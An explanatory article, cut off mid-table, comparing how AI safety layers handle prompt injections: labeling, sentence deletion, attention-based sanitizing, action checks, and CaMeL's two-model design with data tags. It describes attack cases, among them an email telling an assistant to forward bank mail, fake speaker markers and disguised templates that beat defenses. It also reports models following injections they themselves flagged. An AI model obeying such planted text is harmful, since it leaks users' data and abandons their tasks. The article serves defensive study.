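# Should safety layers hide adversarial inputs from AI models or show them labeled?

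## What can a safety layer do with text it suspects?

A safety layer is software around an AI model that inspects or changes what the model reads, writes or does. Companies build them because people write text meant to make a model leak data, misuse its tools or break its rules. When a safety layer suspects that text is an attack, it can keep the text from the model, or it can pass the text on with a label and leave the model to reason about it.

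This choice comes up in at least four places. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, read web pages and emails that strangers wrote. Chatbots receive requests for forbidden answers. Developers decide which documents to train a model on. And when one model supervises another, somebody has to decide how much of the supervised model's text the supervisor should see. Agents are the easiest place to start because every option is available there.

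### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. In an email assistant, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the body of every email go into one sequence. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output of an agent's tools enters the same sequence as the system prompt and the markers that separate speakers. Those markers are tokens too, so an attacker can try to imitate them.

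Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which fix a command's structure before any outside text is added, so the database treats that text only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model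 may do so.

Developers try to draw a boundary by wrapping each part of the stream in a role tag (system, user, tool output and so on) and training models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect the way a model internally represents text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize the tag. When they applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b, the style of the text outweighed its tag. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents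 leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least role confusion and 70% of the time where they found the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defense, including better training, can prevent every attack on a model that represents instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. The proof doesn't rule out defenses that make attacks rare. The overview *SoK* (2026) reports that researchers broadly agree the problem can be contained but not solved.

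### Who the attacker is

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in content, such as a web page or an email, that a model processes for someone else. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules or its developer's. The two often share techniques, and Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing the terms.

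Prompt injection and jailbreaking differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, it is the user. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the user as the victim when the instruction comes from an outside source. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly. It calls the planted kind "indirect" and also includes "direct prompt injection", in which the user tries to override the application designer's instructions. Keeping "prompt injection" for planted content alone is clearer, because the two situations call for different defenses.

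Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, suggests screening user messages for jailbreaks with a small model and throttling or banning repeat offenders. Banning makes no sense against prompt injection, because the user did nothing wrong and still wants the summary or booking they asked for. The safety layer therefore has to stop the planted instruction and let the user's task continue. Prompt injection also leaves the layer more options, because deleting a hostile sentence from an email usually leaves the rest useful, whereas a jailbreak attempt often contains no harmless request to answer.

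### One email, six responses

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email and list the payments due. One message, from a supplier, contains a new delivery date, then an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's bank correspondence to an outside address, then the amount of an invoice.

The safety layer can simply pass the email unchanged. Everything then depends on the model's own training.

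It can add a source mark, a label that records where the text came from. Anthropic's guide recommends placing outside text only in the part of the conversation reserved for tool results, and wrapping it in JSON, a structured data format, with fields for the source and the sender. Our supplier's message would arrive as the body of an inbound email from a named address. The format also escapes quotation marks inside the body, so an attacker cannot close the quotation early and continue as if outside it. Two related methods treat every tool output the same way. Spotlighting transforms outside text so that it stands apart from instructions, and sandwiching repeats the user's task before and after that text. *MetaPI* (2026) notes that neither method calls a model or judges the content. Source marks are convenient because they don't need a detector, which is a program, often a smaller model, that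 judges whether a text is an attack, so the supplier's email gets the same mark whether or not it contains the hostile sentence.

A warning labels a particular text as suspect, so it does depend on a detector. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector used in Claude Code, a programming agent. It scans the files, web pages and command outputs that the agent is about to read. When something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the content. In the email example, the model would read the delivery date, the invoice amount and the hostile sentence, along with a notice that someone may be trying to redirect it.

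The remaining responses all remove text. The layer can cut the suspect sentence and leave a placeholder, so the model can tell something is missing. The sanitizer in *SPILLWAY* (2026) does this with fixed rules and no model call, replacing suspicious passages with inert text before the agent reads them. Such rules still count as a detector, since somebody had to decide which patterns look hostile. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a version in which a language model rewrites the text and replaces every instruction it finds with a fixed token.

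The layer can also delete the sentence silently. The assistant would then see a short, ordinary email with a date and an amount, and no sign of an attack. PromptArmor, a defense that both *No More, No Less* and *MetaPI* evaluate, uses a detector model to check each tool output and removes whatever the detector flags. If the detector flags nothing, the agent receives the original text unchanged.

Finally, the layer can block the whole email. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a graded policy for Gemini. The system blocks the response if every file or email in a request contains malicious instructions, and filters out the malicious ones if only some do. Google says that when a user asks for a summary of several emails, Gemini leaves out the malicious one and displays a notice that it excluded some content for security reasons. A system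 can notify the user this way without giving the model a placeholder or warning, and vice versa, while silent deletion informs neither the user nor the model. Blocking the whole email removes the attack even if the detector flags the wrong sentence in it, but the user also loses the invoice.

### Three rates

Comparing these responses requires three measurements. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts or actions that a detector flags. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

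Recall and the false positive rate pull against each other. Most detectors produce a score, and a designer chooses how high the score must be before the text counts as an attack. A lower bar catches more attacks and flags more innocent text. Anthropic's report on Claude Code contains a measured example, although for a classifier that judges the agent's actions and never sees the incoming text. Its fast first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After the engineers added a slower second look at everything the first stage had stopped, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The figures for misses rest on only 52 dangerous actions.)

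Detectors of hostile text face the same tension. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from real websites and paired each attacked page with a clean copy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, asked to classify the pages in HTML form, flagged 14.3% of the clean ones. Half of the test pages contained attacks, so the model's published accuracy implies a recall of about 97%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of clean pages, but its recall was roughly 80%. A far smaller detector trained on the paper's own collection did better on both measures, with about 98% recall and a false positive rate of 1.35%. It was tested on pages from the same collection, which probably helped.

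The attack success rate depends on how success is defined. Chen, Li and colleagues check whether the model's answer contains a string that signals success, such as a phishing link. In some of their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a program inspects the agent's answer and the state of its files, messages and tools to see whether the attacker's whole goal was achieved. By that measure, injections copied unchanged from the web succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks across seven agents.

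### What removal and warnings leave behind

These rates allow some simple accounting. Let r be the detector's recall. Let s₀ be the chance that the model obeys an attack that nobody flagged, and s₁ the chance that it obeys one that carries a warning. Under removal, the only attacks that can succeed are those that the detector missed. Under a warning, the same missed attacks can succeed, and so can some of the flagged ones, because the model still reads them. The attack success rates are then:

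Clean removal: (1 − r) × s₀

Warning: (1 − r) × s₀ + r × s₁

The formula for a warning has an extra term, r × s₁, which is never negative. With the same detector at the same setting, a warning can therefore never be safer than clean removal, though it is equally safe if the model never obeys flagged text.

Warnings do less damage than removal when a detector wrongly flags a harmless email. Removal destroys part of the email, while a warning adds a line of text and leaves everything readable. The designer can therefore make the detector more sensitive, so that it catches a larger share of attacks than it could if flagged text were removed.

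All the numbers in this example are invented. The strict setting has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The sensitive setting has a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 5%. The model obeys 20% of unflagged attacks and 1% of flagged ones.

| Response | Detector setting | Attacks that succeed | Effect on 10,000 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Strict | 2.0% | 50 lose text |
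| Warning | Strict | 2.9% | 50 carry a needless warning |
| Removal | Sensitive | 0.2% | 500 lose text |
| Warning | Sensitive | about 1.2% | 500 carry a needless warning |

Removal at the sensitive setting stops the most attacks by a wide margin. If an organization can accept 500 damaged emails in every 10,000, it has no reason, based on these numbers, to consider another option. If it can accept only 50, its realistic options are strict removal, which lets 2.0% of attacks succeed, and a sensitive warning, which lets about 1.2% succeed. The warning also does less harm to the handling of harmless emails than strict removal does, as long as a needless warning is less than a tenth as harmful as a damaged email.

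If s₁ rises from 1% to about 1.8%, the sensitive warning is no safer than strict removal, and above that removal is safer. The warning therefore has to cut the model's obedience about elevenfold, from 20% to 1.8%, just to match strict removal. As detectors improve, it has to cut obedience even further. If strict removal already caught 98% of attacks, a warning with 99% recall would have to cut obedience about a hundredfold.

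Whether models respond that strongly to a warning has to be tested, and a finding from Chen, Zhang and colleagues is a reason not to assume it. They had models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. The models received no warning during the task, so this does not measure s₁, but it does show that a model able to recognize an attack may still follow it.

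The formulas also assume that missed attacks are, on average, as persuasive as caught ones, but detectors do not miss at random. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2, a small open detector, gave an average attack probability of 0.072 to embedded instructions with harmful content and only 0.005 to those with harmless wording, though the latter are still injections. If Ye and colleagues are right that an instruction succeeds by sounding like the user, a calm, ordinary request might both evade the detector and persuade the model more often. Suppose the model obeyed 40% of missed attacks instead of 20%. In the invented example, strict removal would then leave 4.0% and the sensitive warning about 1.4%, so the error would hurt the option with lower recall much more. Missed attacks could also be less persuasive than caught ones, which would reverse the correction.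 An attacker who studies the detector can also lower its recall.

Calling removal "clean" assumes that it deletes the entire instruction from every attack the detector catches. But a program that splits an email into sentences and drops the suspicious ones may leave half of an instruction behind. Suppose 5% of caught attacks still contain a usable instruction after deletion, and the model obeys 20% of those, the same rate as for any other unflagged attack. Then 1% of caught attacks succeed, the same share as with the warning in the invented example, so removal no longer has an advantage at equal settings.

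## How well does deleting injected instructions work?

Deletion fails when the safety layer misses an injection, and can fail when the layer removes only part of one. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen and colleagues tested two simple ways of removing text after a detector has flagged a document.

Segment removal splits the document into sentences, runs the detector on each, drops the ones it flags and joins the rest. Extraction removal uses a second model, trained on documents with planted instructions, to copy out the instruction it finds. A program then finds the longest stretch of text shared by the copy and the document, and deletes it from the document.

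The test used 900 trivia questions, each with a web document that contains the answer. Chen and colleagues planted a phishing, advertising or propaganda instruction at the beginning, middle or end of each document, and tried five ways of wording the attack. Instructions at the end were usually the most dangerous. Without a defense, Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B followed 47% to 83% of the instructions planted there, depending on the wording. Segment removal cut this to between 0.1% and 14.4%, and extraction removal to between 0.1% and 3.4%.

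Extraction did much worse when the instruction was not at the end of the document. One wording puts a fake answer before the instruction so the user's task looks finished. The better extraction model removed 98% of these instructions from the end of a document but only 42% from the middle. Segment removal took out 83% from the end and 98% from the middle.

These results test the removal formula from the previous section, (1 − r) × s₀. With the fake-answer wording at the end of a document, segment removal left 17.3% of the instructions in place. Without a defense, the three models in the test followed 76%, 96% and 85% of such instructions, so the formula predicts attack success rates of 13.1%, 16.7% and 14.8%. The measured rates were 14.4%, 16.9% and 14.9%. For the plainest wording, the formula can overestimate the rate. It predicts 4.9% for the Qwen2 model, but the measured rate was 0.8%,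 so the instructions that removal missed in that case were less effective than average.

Deletion changed the models' accuracy on clean documents by less than 0.3 percentage points, even though the detector, which was trained on Wikipedia passages, wrongly flagged 12.4% of the clean web documents. A false alarm does little harm if the next step deletes only a sentence or two. Trivia questions are a lenient test of this, though, because the answer often depends on a single fact. The method requires running a small classifier once per sentence.

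### AgentDojo and PromptArmor

Answering a question about a document is simpler than most of what agents do. The usual test for agents is AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email, calendar and files, and has 97 user tasks. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as leaking data, and plants the attacker's instruction somewhere the agent is likely to read it. The original version has 629 test cases and a later one has 949. After each run, a program compares the state of the accounts, messages and files with the expected state, and scores the user's task and the attacker's separately. Researchers usually report the attack success rate and the share of user tasks that the agent completes with and without an attack.

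*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses AgentDojo to test a remover that needs no training. The remover prompts an ordinary language model to flag any injection in a tool result and copy it out. The copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the remover turns the copied words into a search pattern that allows any characters between them, and deletes whatever matches.

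The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without a defense, attackers reached their goal in 54.5% of cases, counting an attack as successful if any of four standard wordings worked. That rate fell to 0.47% with GPT-4o as the guard and to zero with GPT-4.1. The GPT-4o guard wrongly flagged 0.07% of clean tool results, and the GPT-4.1 guard wrongly flagged 0.56%. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 64% to 69% with GPT-4o and to 72% with GPT-4.1. So GPT-4.1 detected nearly all the injections as a guard, although it followed many of the same ones as an agent.

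Weaker guards did not perform as well. GPT-3.5 had not learned the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of attacks. When Shi and colleagues added a definition to its prompt, it missed only 16% but flagged 11% of clean results. The smallest open model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 76% of attacks when it reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family came close to GPT-4.1. PromptArmor therefore requires an extra call to a fairly capable model for every tool result.

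### The same method on other text

PromptArmor did much worse on documents. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied a way of making training data in which models write questions about a piece of a document and then answer them from the same text. They took pieces from a machine-learning paper, a set of clinical records and a collection of research papers, and planted a short instruction in the middle of each. They tested 17 types of instruction on six open models, and a judge model decided whether each answer followed the planted instruction or the real request.

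| Filter | Answers that followed the planted instruction | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 100% |
| Keywords and patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier of the BERT family | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |

The crudest method in the table performs best. It splits the text into sentences and paragraphs and drops any that contain typical override phrases or read like a policy. It needs no model, so it takes almost no compute.

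This result may not hold for other attacks or other kinds of text. The planted texts were things like refusal templates, policy blocks and imitation system messages, which such patterns are written to match, and nobody reworded them to get past the filter. The clean text was also easy to filter correctly, because clinical records and research papers seldom contain instructions to the reader. An office inbox is full of requests, and a pattern filter might delete many of them. Still, the table shows that a language model isn't automatically a better detector than a list of phrases, at least for attacks that use familiar phrases.

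Injections are also harder to catch in long contexts. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted injections at random places in contexts of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. PromptArmor's code was not public, so they rebuilt it with GPT-4o, the guard that had missed 0.23% of injections in AgentDojo. Attacks on the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 74% of the time without a defense and 56% of the time with PromptArmor, averaged over six datasets. DataSentinel, another detector, flagged every document whether or not it contained an attack, and Meta's Prompt Guard missed 50% to 99% of the attacks, depending on the dataset. A detector that judges a long report as a whole can easily overlook a single injected sentence.

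### Deleting what a model would obey

PISanitizer, the method that Geng and colleagues propose, doesn't try to decide whether a document contains an attack. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The steps are:

1. A small open model receives the document with an order to do whatever the document tells it to do.
2. The model produces a single token of its answer.
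3. The program reads off how much attention that token paid to each token of the document. It averages these weights within each layer of the model and keeps the highest layer's average.
4. It smooths the values, finds the peaks and merges peaks that lie close together.
5. If the strongest group of tokens exceeds a threshold, the program deletes it. It then repeats the process, up to five times, in case there are more injections.

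The small model has no tools, so it does no harm by following the injection. This is a problem for the attacker because an instruction that models readily follow also tends to draw a lot of attention, which makes it easier to find.

On the six datasets, sanitizing reduced attack success rates from between 27% and 97% to at most 1%. Clean documents lost less than one token on average. In attacked documents, sanitizing removed 90% of the injected tokens, but about a fifth of all deleted tokens were legitimate text. These deletions lowered performance mainly in code completion, where Llama 3.1 scored 0.42 on clean files and 0.37 on sanitized ones. Sanitizing took about 1.8 seconds per document on a high-end GPU.

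The method also helped a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5. It resisted most of these attacks, but when continuing code it followed the planted instruction 68% of the time. Its completion score was 0.24 under attack, 0.73 after sanitizing and 0.75 on clean files.

PISanitizer assumes that the data contains no instructions of its own. That was mostly true of the government reports, news stories and research papers in the test. If a user asked about a manual, its steps might attract the same attention as an attack, and PISanitizer would then delete them.

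### Pruning by logical relation

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, a system for finding sentences that don't fit the user's request. It uses a small model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The model outputs only probabilities, so an attacker cannot get it to carry out an instruction.

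For each sentence, SONAR computes two numbers. The first, a, is the probability that the user's request supports the sentence minus the probability that it contradicts it. The second, c, is the probability that the sentence contradicts the request. The suspicion score is

q = Z(c) + Z(−a)

where Z converts a value into standard deviations from the average for that document. A sentence counts as a seed if its score lies at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average, and so does any sentence that reads like a command. SONAR then spreads outward from the seeds. It adds neighboring sentences that also fit the request badly, as well as sentences with a strong logical link to a seed, and deletes the whole set.

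Datta and colleagues tested SONAR on AlpacaFarm, a set of 208 instructions that each come with a short text. With Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1.9% of cases. When the researchers switched off the spreading and deleted only the seeds, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. Half-deleted injections can therefore still work. The leftovers in Geng and colleagues' test did not have this effect, probably because a tenth of an instruction's tokens seldom forms a usable command, whereas an intact neighboring sentence often does. SONAR was weaker on the coding tasks of BIPIA, another benchmark, where 15% of attacks succeeded, compared with 83% for an undefended model.

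SONAR is fast, taking 0.04 seconds for a clean text and about 0.3 seconds for the most complicated attacks. But it deletes the most suspicious sentence even when none stands out, so nearly every clean text loses something. The clean texts in AlpacaFarm averaged only 2.2 sentences, so one sentence was often half of the material. Across five models, the score on clean inputs fell by 4.3 percentage points on average. The harm is probably greater than that, because the score is based on whether the model still attempted the user's task, not on whether its answer was correct.

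### Strong defenses or weak tests?

Attack success rates near zero have become common enough that some researchers distrust them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a "firewall" between an agent and its tools, got perfect scores with it, and then investigated whether the benchmarks were too easy.

The most important part of the firewall is the Sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's task and each tool result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, it reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. The agent completed 69% of user tasks under attack, up from 50%, but 74% without an attack, down from 83%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that repeatedly failed on clean data. In seven of them, the Sanitizer had kept the necessary information and the agent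 made a mistake. In the other two, the Sanitizer had deleted something the task needed. Because it rewrites every tool result, the Sanitizer used 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, though about half as many input tokens.

The benchmarks had serious faults. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaced text that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. Some scoring rules were too strict. In one task, the agent had to send a summary to a colleague, and it failed if the colleague received any other message. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed these faults, the undefended agent's completion rate under attack rose from 61% to 72%. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's toolkit and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools,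 the attack success rate without any defense dropped from 74% to 9%.

The standard attacks were also weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote seven new templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy attack. They tried these on AgentDojo's Slack tasks wherever a standard attack had failed. The templates raised the total success rate from 8% to 72% against PromptArmor and from 0% to 12.5% against the Sanitizer. When a model then revised the attacks in response to the defense, the totals rose to 75.5% and 30%.

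The perfect scores were therefore largely due to the tests. The Sanitizer still held up much better than PromptArmor, a difference that barely appeared under AgentDojo's standard attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this difference to how the two defenses are designed. PromptArmor has to recognize the injection and copy it out, while the Sanitizer writes a new version of the data and explains what it left out.

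Apart from those two totals, every attack success rate given so far comes from a fixed set of attacks not adapted to the defense. Chen et al. and Alimaskina et al. tested only fixed attacks. The PromptArmor, PISanitizer and SONAR papers also report tests with attacks that adapt to their defenses, which are a harder test and a separate subject.

### Blocking the action is not enough

A system could also leave the injection in place and stop the agent from following it. *SPILLWAY* (November 2026) makes the clearest case for deleting the text anyway. It combines the rule-based sanitizer described earlier with a check on the agent's actions. Before the agent sends a message or payment, the check examines the recipient. It accepts one that the user named or that a tool returned in a structured field, such as an email's sender line. It normally refuses an address that appears only in free text,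 because attackers write their instructions there.

In the standard AgentDojo test, this check stopped every attack without any help from the sanitizer. But *SPILLWAY* argues that even when the action is blocked, an agent that has taken in the planted instruction tends to keep pursuing the attacker's goal and neglect the user's request. In the supplier email example, the check would stop the assistant from forwarding the bank correspondence, but the assistant might keep trying and never list the payments the user asked about.

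The most direct evidence comes from running the same agent, built on the small open model Qwen3 8B, with the check alone and with both the check and the sanitizer. Adding the sanitizer raised the share of user tasks completed under attack by 10.5 percentage points on the Slack tasks and by 10 points on the travel tasks. The check kept every attack from succeeding in both setups, so the gain must come from what else the agent did.

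The results on office tasks support the same conclusion. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 82.5% of the tasks without an attack and 39.8% with one, although the attacker succeeded in only 18.4% of cases. The injections evidently ruined many tasks without achieving the attacker's goal. With SPILLWAY, the agent completed 86.3% under attack. This also rules out the fault that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in AgentDojo as the main cause of the drop, because the agent could not have completed these tasks if the injections had overwritten the data needed for them.

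A third comparison uses ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers between speakers in a conversation. It pits SPILLWAY against ROPE, a defense that blocks actions and deletes nothing. ROPE completes fewer tasks even without an attack, so the fair measure is how much of its normal performance each system keeps:

| Qwen3 8B agent | Office tasks: clean → attacked | Share kept | Slack tasks: clean → attacked | Share kept |
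|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 42.5% → 5.2% | 12% | 61.9% → 9.5% | 15% |
| ROPE (blocks only) | 32.5% → 15.7% | 48% | 28.6% → 16.2% | 57% |
| SPILLWAY (deletes and blocks) | 45.0% → 42.1% | 94% | 47.6% → 33.3% | 70% |

The agent kept about half of its usefulness with blocking alone, and most of it when the text was also deleted. The two systems differ in other ways, so the table is weaker evidence than the test with and without the sanitizer.

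Some of the paper's measurements go against the argument. In a variant of the office tasks, the malicious emails came from the attacker's own address, so that address appeared in a structured field. The undefended agent carried out the attack in only one of 126 cases and completed 60.3% of the user tasks. It completed 61.1% with the check alone and 54.8% with the sanitizer added, which is eight tasks fewer than with the check alone. Repeated runs of an earlier version varied by up to about four points, so part of this gap may be chance. The standard attack produced a similar result on the full set of office tasks. The Qwen3 8B agent obeyed only 2% of injections, and it completed 43.4% of user tasks without a defense and 38.2% with SPILLWAY.

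On this evidence, deleting injections helps the user's task when they would otherwise divert the agent, but can hurt it when they wouldn't. None of these studies measured diversion separately for the strongest current models. Injections copied from real websites rarely succeeded in the *BrowseSafe++* tests, but a low attack success rate does not prove that the agent stayed on the user's task, as the GPT-4o-mini result shows.

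All of SPILLWAY's results also come from prepared attacks. One of the sanitizer's rules matches the delimiters of AgentDojo's standard attack, so its success in deleting that attack was close to guaranteed. The other attacks were recordings, including some that their developers had optimized against different defenses. The hardest of these, from an attacker model called PISmith, succeeded 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY and 56.8% of the time against an undefended agent. Under this attack, the agent completed only 26% of its user tasks with SPILLWAY and 13% with no defense.

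## Can an agent do its job without reading untrusted text?

Deletion works only if the safety layer finds the injection first. A stricter design keeps all outside text, hostile or harmless, from the model that chooses the agent's actions. An attacker then has no detector to evade, but the model has to plan without seeing the material it is working on.

### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools, on the assumption that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, connects the two models and never shows the privileged model any free text the quarantined model wrote.

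Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarize $VAR1. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model only that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller displays the summary. Throughout this process, the privileged model uses only the variable names and never reads the email or the summary.

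Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on, because a single word like "invoice" is too short to contain an instruction.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described another flaw, which Willison had not noticed, in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. He discussed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him a document. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return a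 different address. Every planned step still runs in the right order, but the document goes to the attacker.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It never reads what the tools return.
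2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step needs information from outside text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from untrusted text counts as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

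These tags resemble source marks, but software reads them instead of the model, so no wording can persuade the reader to ignore them.

For the request "Send the report to the address in Bob's latest email", the program might look like this:

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report",
                                email, format=EmailAddress)
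report  = get_file("report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, subject="Report", attachment=report)
```

Now suppose that Bob's email contains an injection.

| Part of the action | Where it comes from | Can the injection change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools run, and in what order | The program | No |
| Subject line | The program | No |
| Attachment | The user's request | No |
| Recipient | Bob's email | Yes, but the address carries an "untrusted" tag |

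*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, ran a similar email task with an injection and got the same result. The subject and body stayed as planned, and the recipient's address kept its untrusted label.

The policy might then allow known addresses and require the user's approval for any other. It can't distinguish a new address that Bob wants from one that an attacker wrote, so the user gets the same request in both cases. If the user approves the attacker's address without looking, the attacker gets the report. Willison worries that people who face constant approval requests start agreeing to everything. A policy that accepts any known address could also let the injection substitute a different known address and send the report to the wrong colleague.

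### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines control-flow integrity, the property that CaMeL provides. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values returned during the run. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never leaves a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch.

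The guarantee doesn't cover the content of the values. If the user asks for a summary of the supplier's email, an injection can make the quarantined model state the wrong invoice amount or the attacker's account number. The program runs as planned and the summary goes only to the user, so no policy on tool calls is violated, but the user may still pay the wrong account.

Policies do help when corrupted content would leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes an email-answering agent whose quarantined model can also read the user's private notes. An injection makes that model copy the notes into the reply. The two-model split alone doesn't stop the plan from sending them, but adding tags lets the policy refuse. The refusal can itself leak information if the attacker can see the refused request and its arguments.

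Tags also have to track which data influenced a program's decisions. If a program sends a fixed, harmless message only when the notes contain a certain word, the message reveals something about the notes even though none of its text came from them. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this leak. But according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these dependencies, so a variable can keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined its value.

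The influence of outside text is harder to track in agents that don't run a fixed program, because the model may paraphrase what it reads, base a decision on it or save it in memory for a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which traces these kinds of influence. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it found connections between outside text and later actions much more reliably than FIDES, a tag-based system from Microsoft. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it can show that an injection influenced an action but cannot stop the action.

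### Several agents

The guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator delegates work to a database agent and a messaging agent. All three ran CaMeL, without policies on their tool calls. The researchers planted an injection in the database, and the user asked for a summary of job applicants. The orchestrator's program fetched the records, had the quarantined model summarize them, and inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

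Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if any tool returns untrusted text. In their fix, multi-CaMeL, each request has an instruction and a separate set of named values. The interpreter doesn't let the instruction depend on any tool's output, and the receiving planner cannot read the values. They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that splits each suite's tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

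### Fewer finished tasks

CaMeL's completion rates on AgentDojo vary widely. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists earlier scores for CaMeL running on OpenAI's o4-mini, which completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the suite, while one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about half of the tasks in three suites and 1.4% in the travel suite. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The developers of a competing system adapted CaMeL's code for that test, so it may have understated CaMeL's performance.

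The multi-agent tests are a cleaner comparison because the same models ran with and without the design. Splitting up the tools hardly changed the undefended scores, so the results are a reasonable guide to ordinary AgentDojo too.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
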